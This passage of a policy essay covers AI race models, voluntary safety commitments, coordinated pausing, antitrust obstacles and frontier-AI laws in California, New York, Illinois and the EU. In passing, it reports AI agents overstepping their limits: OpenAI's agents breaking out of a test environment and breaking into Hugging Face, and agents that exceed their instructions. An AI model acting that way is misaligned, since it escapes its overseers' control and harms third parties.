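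Han and colleagues studied what such an agreement would need. In the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), safe teams spend resources on precautions in every round, while unsafe teams move faster but may lose their gains in a setback. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes the same game with added income during the race, which teams share in proportion to their speed.

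In a race between two teams where only the final prize counts, each has a 50% chance of winning if both work safely. If only one team skips safety precautions, it wins unless it has a setback, so skipping them improves its odds as long as the chance of a setback is below 50%. If both teams skip them, neither gets ahead and both risk a setback.

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), Han and colleagues let teams choose whether to sign a safety pledge, and punished only those that signed and then broke it. They found this led to good outcomes in all the short races they considered, whether other teams or an institution did the punishing. Punishing every team that took risks could do harm, because some of those risks were worth taking.

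In this model, a setback hurts only the team that took the risk. Armstrong and colleagues assumed instead that a disaster would hurt everyone, which is closer to what people fear from frontier AI. A company considers only its own share of the harm when it decides how careful to be, so it will take too much risk even if it calculates perfectly. The pledges in the model also carried penalties for breaking them, unlike most of the promises AI companies have made so far.

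### Competing on trust

Amodei has long argued that competition can also improve safety, through what he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic set out to show that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that rivals would have to compete on safety too.

Suppose the game also includes a preference among customers and employees for careful companies, worth t points to a company that is careful. A careful company then earns 3 + t points against a careful rival and t against a fast one, while a fast company earns 4 and 1. Being careful is the better choice against either rival if t is more than 1, so the disagreement about the race to the top is mostly about how large t is.

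For some risks, developers probably have a large commercial incentive to improve safety. A bank won't give an agent access to its accounts if the agent sometimes exceeds its instructions, so a developer that fixes this fault can expect more business. The thezvi post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* argues that the laboratories are "massively underinvesting" in alignment even by their own selfish standards, and that fixing this would increase sales.

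Companies have little commercial incentive to reduce risks to people who aren't their customers. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim was another company, and people who used ChatGPT to write emails lost nothing. Customers also can't compare how likely two developers are to lose control of a future model.

Anthropic has succeeded commercially, but its caution may not be the reason, and it was speeding up for much of that time. Still, the claim that no company can slow down alone is too strong. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes a post in which Amodei says Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. OpenAI has paused training too. A leading company can evidently withstand a delay of a few weeks, but it is less clear that it could withstand the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would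 greatly reduce the danger.

### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Other industries have tried to regulate themselves after accidents. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. A few years later, the main American chemical trade association created Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety principles that every member had to adopt, but nobody punished members that ignored them.

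In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with other chemical companies. They used the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government. Members were improving more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because some companies will join for the reputation and then do little to earn it.

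Companies with something to hide may have been keener to join, so the comparison doesn't prove that joining made companies worse. But if membership is no sign of better behaviour, that counts against a voluntary programme. King and Lenox could find this out only because a law required factories to publish their emissions. AI companies have no equivalent duty to publish how much computing power they use for safety, so a similar study of their promises would have much less data. The chemical association later required members to get outside certification.

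American nuclear operators did better. In 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It sends teams of experienced staff, including people from other operators, to inspect and grade each plant. The grades are confidential, but chief executives hear them in front of their peers, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explained that operators took this seriously because another serious accident at any plant could have led the public to demand that all of them close.

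Peer pressure didn't always work. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner didn't fix the problems. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent a damning report to the owner's board, and senior executives left. The institute's criticism was far more effective once the regulator had closed the plant.

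AI companies have less reason than nuclear operators to help one another. In 1979 most American electricity companies were local monopolies, so they could teach each other how to run a reactor safely without losing customers. OpenAI and Anthropic both have an interest in avoiding an accident that would turn the public against AI, but they compete for nearly every customer, and they have no regulator that can shut down an unsafe training run.

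### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of several leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". thezvi gives its full text and counts 1,224 signatures. The signatories warned that automated AI research might speed up progress until nobody could understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", but that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

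The letter asked for the means to slow down rather than an actual slowdown. Peter Wildeford, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support, so an employee could sign without believing that the danger was close.

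The signatories were senior but not typical of their colleagues. A count in thezvi's article suggests that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed soon after publication, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and DeepMind. These shares are rough because the staff numbers come from LinkedIn. thezvi also noted that SpaceX's AI business was conspicuously missing. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, so it was not simply a revolt against management. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording, Axios reported.

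Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, thought the letter was too mild. He compared the companies to engineers who know their bridge may well collapse but open their joint statement by promising better commutes. Officials would close such a bridge. His criticism is fair if disaster is as likely as he thinks. But a stronger letter would probably have lost the signatures of people who disagree with him about that likelihood, and the request for tools makes sense under either view.

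The government already had some ability to delay AI companies. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because of officials' concerns. But the signatories worried mainly that a company would use a model internally to build the next one, and delaying a release doesn't stop that. To prevent it, inspectors would have to check what a company was training and how much of the research its models were doing.

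Computing power is the most promising thing for inspectors to check. *on restraining ai development for the sake of safety* points out that frontier AI needs large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments some leverage. Inspectors can count chips and measure the electricity a data centre uses. They would find it harder to tell whether a company was using its chips to improve a model or to serve customers, and harder still to notice that its AI had found a way to train better models with the same chips.

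### Amodei's plan and the replies to it

On 12 September, Amodei published a three-step plan. The first step was embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, taking seriously the problem of checking compliance. He expected some steps to be much harder than others and did not insist on a strict order.

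*AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains what an agreement between companies might contain. For example, if a model could exploit software vulnerabilities at a certain success rate, it might need to pass specified alignment tests before its developer trained it further. Companies could also restrict how much computing power they use for training, how they design training runs, or how they use AI to improve AI.

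Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in significant ways, so studying their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. Researchers can now study these faults in real systems. This is a reasonable argument for slowing down later than 2023. But researchers could have used a pause in 2023 to improve tests and security, which were both still inadequate when OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment.

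Amodei also hopes that companies in democracies can slow down together without giving up the United States' lead. The race model helps to show how hard this would be, because the size of a leader's lead limits how careful it can be. If Chinese companies were six months behind, American companies could spend about six months on safety before the Chinese caught up. For the extra year or two that he wants, China would have to slow down as well, or progress there would have to be slower than in the United States.

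Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support for the essay. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and mentioned that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns.

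President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world "a HOAX". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". He thinks disaster is unlikely and coming second is terrible, and in the race models, a player with those beliefs should race.

Chinese state media treated the plan as a way to hold China back. China Daily called it a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", and the Global Times said the plan would use technological barriers to keep China out of the global governance of AI. Their suspicion was predictable, since Amodei openly wanted democracies to keep their lead. A country is unlikely to agree to slow down if it thinks the purpose is to keep it behind.

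### Who would gain from a slowdown

The accusation that Anthropic uses safety to hurt its competitors is older than the essay. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) thought Anthropic's leaders believed what they were saying.

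Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) makes the economic case against the plan. It argues that accepting embedded evaluators is a burden for a company, but becomes an advantage if the government then imposes the same requirement on rivals that are less ready for it. The article borrows Bruce Yandle's account of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because they sold alcohol illegally. In Il Foglio's view, Amodei is both a Baptist and a bootlegger, since he believes in the regulation and also stands to gain from it.

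The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* says that new companies would struggle to pay for compliance, and that some of the evaluators Amodei favours have financial or family ties to Anthropic's leaders. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but observes that he wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares to the public.

These are good reasons to examine the plan's details, but they don't show that it is wrong. Yandle's Baptists may have been right about alcohol even though bootleggers supported the same laws. Amodei's essay also undermines the claim that he simply wants the industry to regulate itself. In a passage The American Conservative quotes, he wrote that the most effective way to slow progress would be regulation covering all American frontier companies, including those that refuse to cooperate.

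In the race model, having fewer teams makes the race safer. A rule that drove small developers out of business could therefore reduce the danger, but it could also give Anthropic and OpenAI more power over prices and customers. This makes the disagreement between people who worry about disaster and people who worry about monopoly harder to settle, because both may be right.

The terms of an agreement would be better evidence of Amodei's motives than his essay is. If every company had to halve its rate of progress, the leader would stay ahead. A fixed limit on the computing power used to train a model would affect the largest companies first and let smaller ones catch up. Anthropic would be more convincing if it supported such a limit, though proponents of the race model might object that closer competition is more dangerous.

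### Why an agreement might be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal without considering their benefits. For example, if the only two bakeries in a town agree to make less bread, they break the law even if they say that their customers eat too much. Courts judge other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the good an agreement does for competition against the harm.

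Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a limit on output. If the court decided that the agreement only restricted production, a safety justification would be unlikely to make it legal. An agreement to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable would be much easier to defend.

The Supreme Court considered a similar argument in 1978. A professional society had banned engineers from competing on price, claiming that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the problem, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies would struggle to explain why their case was different, although the disasters they fear would hurt far more people than a dangerous building.

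Four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow down when three of Amodei's rivals publicly supported him on the same day. The plaintiffs cite the July letter as a sign that the coordination began earlier. They say slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent subscribers across the country.

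The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own. They also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They object to competitors deciding "among themselves that competition is too dangerous", in their words as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

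The plaintiffs' evidence of an agreement looks weak. Executives who say publicly that they like a proposal haven't necessarily agreed to carry it out, and the July letter was a request to the government, which the law generally protects. The plaintiffs would also have to show how much better their subscriptions would have been without the alleged agreement. But even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation. A company lawyer who reads the complaint will probably tell the company not to discuss its training schedule with anyone at a rival.

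Companies that want to cooperate can get only limited protection from antitrust law. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act helps some joint research projects, mainly by making courts weigh their benefits and reducing the damages they might have to pay. Federal guidelines once described some collaborations between competitors that officials would normally not challenge. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that the Biden administration withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and that the next administration asked for views on new ones but had not issued any. ITIF, a technology policy institute, called the withdrawal a costly error in its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) and asked for clear safe harbours.

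Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" under antitrust law. The Justice Department can tell companies that it doesn't intend to sue them over a particular plan, but customers could still sue, and only Congress could reliably prevent that. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes resistance from lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies, who fear that an exemption would strengthen the largest developers.

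The White House accord helps a little by giving its signatories a reason to meet regularly. They can probably discuss how to test a model for cyberattack skills, particularly if each company remains free to decide what to do with the results. Agreeing on when to release their next models would be much riskier, and the presence of officials wouldn't necessarily protect them. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, despite their argument that the government had known about the scheme and gone along with it.

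The accord also does not call for anyone to slow down. Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines from the December meeting, and none concerns the pace of development or protection from antitrust law. The auditors that the companies promised to hire could raise the chance of catching a careless company, but the accord contains no penalties.

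### Pausing when a test finds danger

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, had considered many of these problems three years earlier in their paper *Coordinated pausing*. They proposed that developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop training it and pause work on similar models. The developer or a third party would alert other companies, which would also pause work on similar models and stop publishing related research. All the companies would resume work once they had investigated the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

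The 2023 open letter called for a six-month pause whether or not anyone had found a dangerous model. Under coordinated pausing, developers would stop only in response to a particular discovery and could continue unrelated work. This makes a pause less disruptive and easier to justify, but it also makes the scheme depend on tests. Alaga and Schuett left open how serious a test result should be to trigger a pause and how similar another model must be before its developer has to stop.

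They described four versions:

| Version | Why a company would pause | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | A company may prefer bad publicity to a delay |
| Agreement between developers | It has promised its rivals | Antitrust law |
| One auditor for several developers | Its contract with the auditor requires it | The auditor may be organising an unlawful agreement |
| Legal duty | The law requires it | A legislature has to pass the law |

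The voluntary version carries the least antitrust risk if each company decides for itself, but it is also the closest to the game in which going faster is always the best choice. Penalties would make an agreement stronger but also easier to challenge in court. Alaga and Schuett thought a third party might reduce some antitrust concerns. It could keep companies from exchanging secrets, but courts have sometimes found that competitors made an illegal agreement through an intermediary without ever meeting.

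Coordinated pausing also gives companies a reason to test less thoroughly for dangerous capabilities. Suppose a developer can run a thorough test with a 40% chance of finding a dangerous capability, or a superficial one with a 5% chance. If finding the capability means stopping work for three months, the thorough test delays the developer by an average of about five weeks, and the superficial one by less than a week. Its rivals may also prefer the superficial test, since they would have to stop too if the capability were found. An independent auditor that the developers couldn't replace would reduce this incentive.

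Alaga and Schuett's legal version deals with both problems. A company that obeys a law doesn't need an agreement with its rivals, and a regulator can set the testing standard and fine companies that fall short. American companies would still face foreign competitors that the law didn't cover.

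## Whether voluntary work supports the law or replaces it

AI companies have already written safety policies, run tests and let in evaluators. A legislature that wanted to make developers pause, or take any other precaution, could borrow from all of this. But opponents of regulation can cite the same work to argue that no law is needed.

Voluntary work can affect the law in four ways:

1. It can fill a gap until a law comes.
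2. It can supply the law's content, if legislators make every company do what some already do.
3. It can give regulators something to enforce, if the law punishes a company for breaking its own promise.
4. It can keep a law away, if legislators decide that the promises are enough.

Voluntary work replaces law only when it keeps a law from being passed. The same policy can serve different roles over time. A company might write it because no law exists, see a legislature copy it two years later, and then cite it when campaigning against stricter rules.

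### Promises that fill a gap

When the White House announced its voluntary commitments in July 2023, it said it would keep pursuing bipartisan legislation. Tech Brew (2023) called the commitments an interim measure and reported experts' complaints that they lacked enforcement. More than three years later, Congress has not passed a law to replace them.

This doesn't prove that the promises delayed a law, because Congress is slow and divided and might have done nothing without them. But a promise that fills a gap in the law well can make the gap less noticeable and a law seem less urgent. If nobody sets a date for replacing the promise with a law, what was meant to be temporary may stay in place for years.

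The White House accord of September 2026 fills a narrower gap. Illinois will require large AI developers to hire independent auditors starting in January 2028, and the accord's six signatories have agreed to hire theirs by the end of 2026. That gives the companies and their auditors a year to learn how to audit frontier AI before the law requires it. But if Congress overrides the Illinois law before 2028 without replacing it with something similar, only the voluntary audits will remain.

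### How company policies became law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, is the best American example of a law that took its content from voluntary work. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). AI companies had by then been publishing safety frameworks for two years. SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" one, according to the official digest on CalMatters.

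California law now requires a company to "implement" its own framework, and a company that fails to follow it can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The company can still rewrite the framework, but it must publish any major change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Anthropic had no such duty in May 2025, when it dropped the tests it had promised for its fourth safety level.

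SB 53 therefore turns a promise into a legal duty, which also binds large developers that never promised anything. Under the law, the state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious incidents, and the attorney general can sue. The penalty is small, however. A $1 million penalty would have equaled about half an hour of Anthropic's spending on computing in early 2026.

Legislators found it easier to require what companies were already doing than to add new requirements. According to another analysis by the California Legislature, late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and exempted misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. They also let companies keep risk assessments of models they use internally out of public view, though the state still receives confidential summaries. Earlier proposals would also have required third-party audits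 and a "kill switch" for some AI systems, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

SB 53 also lets each company decide how much danger is too much. The blogger Zvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. OpenAI likewise has separate documents for the law and its own policy. This allows a company to leave its ambitious promises out of the document that can be enforced. The separation may also be innocent, since a company's policy can sensibly cover more than a statute does.

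The European Union set a general legal duty and left the details to a voluntary code. Its AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but doesn't specify exactly how. Independent experts, with help from companies and others, drafted a code of practice that was published in July 2025. Developers can sign the code and use it to show that they comply with the act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the act still binds both companies, and they have to show their compliance in some other way.

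New York and Illinois have followed California more closely. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, particularly "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework" (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, and legislators overhauled it in early 2026 to bring it closer to California's. All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

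| | Main duties | Who oversees it | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California's | An office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
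| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar, plus a yearly independent audit | Emergency management agency; attorney general | $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
| EU, AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

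The European penalty is much larger. A company with annual sales of €50 billion could owe up to €1.5 billion, which would matter even to the largest developers.

Among the American laws, the Illinois audit requirement goes furthest beyond a voluntary promise. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, although Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the date as 7 July. An outside auditor will have to check every year whether a company has followed its framework, whereas California may learn that a company has ignored its framework only if an employee reports it or something goes wrong. The auditor will be checking compliance, though, so a company that follows a weak framework could pass.

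### When a broken promise is deception

American consumer law can punish some broken promises even without an AI statute. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive conduct in business. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and is material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choices. Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* describes this test and notes that the commission considers AI products fully subject to it.

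Suppose a developer advertises that an outside laboratory tests every model before release, and then releases an untested model to beat a rival. The commission could act even though no law required the developer to test anything, because the advertisement was specific and false, and a customer might well have chosen the product because of it. The commission would have much more trouble acting on a vague claim that the developer takes safety seriously.

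A company's promise about the future also isn't deceptive just because the company later drops it. The commission would usually have to show that the company never meant to keep the promise, or went on advertising it after abandoning it. Anthropic openly gave up its pledge to pause, so it would have a good defence.

The Federal Trade Commission generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It obtains an order instead, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 after the commission accused it of misleading users about their privacy, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

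The commission opened an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and others in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, and confirmed it on 30 September, the day after the companies signed the accord. The investigation concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers (The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026)).

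The commission then sent subpoenas to both companies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the commission wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with some marketing materials. The request for marketing materials suggests that officials may compare what the companies told customers with what happened. A source also said the commission planned to seek testimony from top executives. Keith's (2026) *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* notes that when the commission confirmed the investigation, it had not said whether it had found any violation or what it might do about one. States can also use their own consumer laws, and Engadget reports that eight state attorneys general have sued OpenAI.

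Consumer law is a poor way to prevent a disaster, because it mostly protects customers from being misled. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, Hugging Face had not relied on OpenAI's advertising. Consumer law also makes specific promises risky, so a cautious lawyer may advise a company to promise less. SB 53 partly solves this by requiring every large developer to publish a framework, so a company can't avoid liability by saying nothing.

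### How companies and officials have resisted laws

SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. Anthropic asked for changes, including less enforcement before any harm had occurred. After legislators made some of the changes, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, exactly a year before he signed SB 53. He objected that it singled out large, expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones.

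Several of the bill's opponents had signed the White House and Seoul commitments by then. But the main arguments were about innovation, which models the bill covered and who should regulate them, so there is little sign that voluntary promises decided the outcome. Asking for a federal law did more than those promises to prevent a state law. OpenAI may sincerely have preferred a single national rule, but Congress was unlikely to pass one soon, which left no state or federal rule in the meantime.

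OpenAI made a related request the next year in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), which asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state requirements if they had signed the EU's code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. This is reasonable for the EU's code, which is backed by a statute, because doing the same paperwork twice does not make a company safer. An agreement with a federal agency is different because the company can choose whether to make one and may be free to leave it, so California would have been accepting a voluntary promise in place of a legal duty.

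By 2026 OpenAI had changed its position and was arguing that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments".

Federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, could have a much larger effect than any company's letter. Suppose a state requires companies to report serious incidents within 24 hours and Congress passes a law that allows 72. If the federal law is a ceiling, it voids the state's stricter deadline. If it is a floor, companies in that state must still report within 24 hours. If Congress or the president blocks state laws without creating any federal duty, only the companies' own promises remain.

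The federal government has tried more than once to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, Broadband Breakfast reports. That December, President Trump issued an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain broadband funds. The order also led the Federal Trade Commission to propose a policy in July 2026 about developers that alter their models' answers to comply with state law (Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy*). The FTC, which is investigating whether AI companies mislead consumers, is therefore also helping to argue that some state AI laws are invalid. The Electronic Privacy Information Center says the FTC has no authority to override those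 laws.

The White House has also intervened before a state law passed. Utah's HB 286, sponsored by Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026, the White House told a leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. The bill had passed a state House committee without dissent but failed in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

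Industry groups defend preemption on grounds of cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that it expects because it assumes companies would adopt AI faster. The association's head, Matt Schruers, makes a stronger argument, that the goal is a harmonised national approach and not preemption for its own sake. Keith reports his example of states that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information needed to do it. A company can't easily obey both rules, and a small one may leave the state.

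Harmonised rules still need substantive requirements. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a framework that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Fiefia objected to a freeze of that length, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI." Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. But the bill would impose federal duties in the same areas, so it would replace state law with federal law rather than voluntary commitments. In November Trahan proposed making the federal duties a minimum that states could exceed.

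Under a federal floor, it can be hard to decide whether a state law is more protective, for example if it requires faster incident reports than federal law does but doesn't require the audits that federal law does. Schruers's members would also still face different rules in different states, although none weaker than the federal ones.

There is less evidence that anyone has used the 2026 accord to stop a law. Trump welcomed it as a way for companies to police themselves and, in the same month, called warnings about AI a hoax, which suggests he sees little need for anything more. But its signatories accepted that writing its steps into law might make sense, and Trahan kept strengthening her bill after they signed. The accord doesn't seem to have settled the matter for voters either. More than half said in a November NBC exit poll, which Lau and colleagues cite, that AI and data centres weighed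 heavily on their choice of candidate.

### The case for flexible rules

Opponents of early legislation are right that a company can correct a bad rule much faster than a legislature can. A bad law can also do harm while it lasts, because companies will spend money complying with it that they could have spent on safety.

BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* defends a middle course, independent self-regulation, as distinct from purely voluntary promises. An outside body applies standards that industry experts help to write, as in advertising and financial reporting, and regulators and courts often adopt those standards. BBB National Programs runs such schemes, so it has an interest in promoting them, but its record in advertising is relevant. It may refer advertisers that ignore its rulings to the Federal Trade Commission, and the scheme is quick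 and cheap partly because this slower, more expensive authority can take over.

The accord has no such authority behind it. David Robinson, the former OpenAI safety leader who has seen how an AI company makes decisions under pressure, called it "no substitute for hard law", and its design supports his view. A signatory that fires its auditor will be embarrassed, but nobody can order it to hire another. This is a reason to back the flexible parts with a legal duty, as the EU did with its code, but not to write every test into a statute.

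### How Anthropic came to ask for binding rules

Anthropic's position has changed as the risks have become clearer, and its reasons show how voluntary work can prepare for a law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 the company expected AI to become dangerous but didn't know exactly how, or how to test for it. He feared that an early law would create pointless requirements and miss the most important risks. Anthropic therefore favoured transparency. Developers would disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents, and legislators could later use this evidence to write more precise rules. The company supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 on this basis.

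By June he thought the evidence had arrived. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill at cyberattacks threatened banks and critical infrastructure. He now wanted rules like those for aircraft. Developers of models above a certain size would have to let a qualified third party test them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, under safeguards against political favouritism. The testers could work for a public agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

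This position is fairly consistent, since transparency was always supposed to come first, but its weakness is the delay. Amodei writes that Congress can take several years to act, and worries that even the new policies are at least a year behind the technology. If legislators wait for clear evidence and then need three years to pass a law, the public will have no law for the first three years of clear danger. A law passed earlier could have avoided this with requirements that took effect only when a model reached a stated level of ability, as Bengio, Hinton and colleagues suggested in 2023.

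In July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body for AI. Such a body could help decide what counts as passing a test, which Amodei's plan leaves open. But standards aren't binding until a law, a contract or an insurer requires them. A private association writes the wiring code that American electricians follow, and the code is binding because states and cities have adopted it as law. A standards body for AI would complement legislation in the same way if legislators adopted its standards, but it would be a substitute for legislation if they treated its existence as a reason to do nothing.

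In October, Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Like the June proposal, it included tests, published safety plans and regular reviews by registered outside evaluators. But it would have made a dangerous model harder to stop. The government could block a model only if officials could foresee an imminent disaster caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control. The disaster would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or severe injuries. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, and every other agency would lose the power to suspend a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

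Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports this alongside Anthropic's statement in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". The draft is consistent with that statement only if it counts as a strong federal law.

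Many people who want stricter rules criticized Anthropic's draft AI bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and feared that passing it would prevent stronger regulation later. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was more favorable at first. In comments reproduced by Zvi in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he called the draft "pretty reasonable" and preferred its rules on auditors' access to information. He added that someone who took safety seriously might still want to limit the government's emergency powers, because a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse them.

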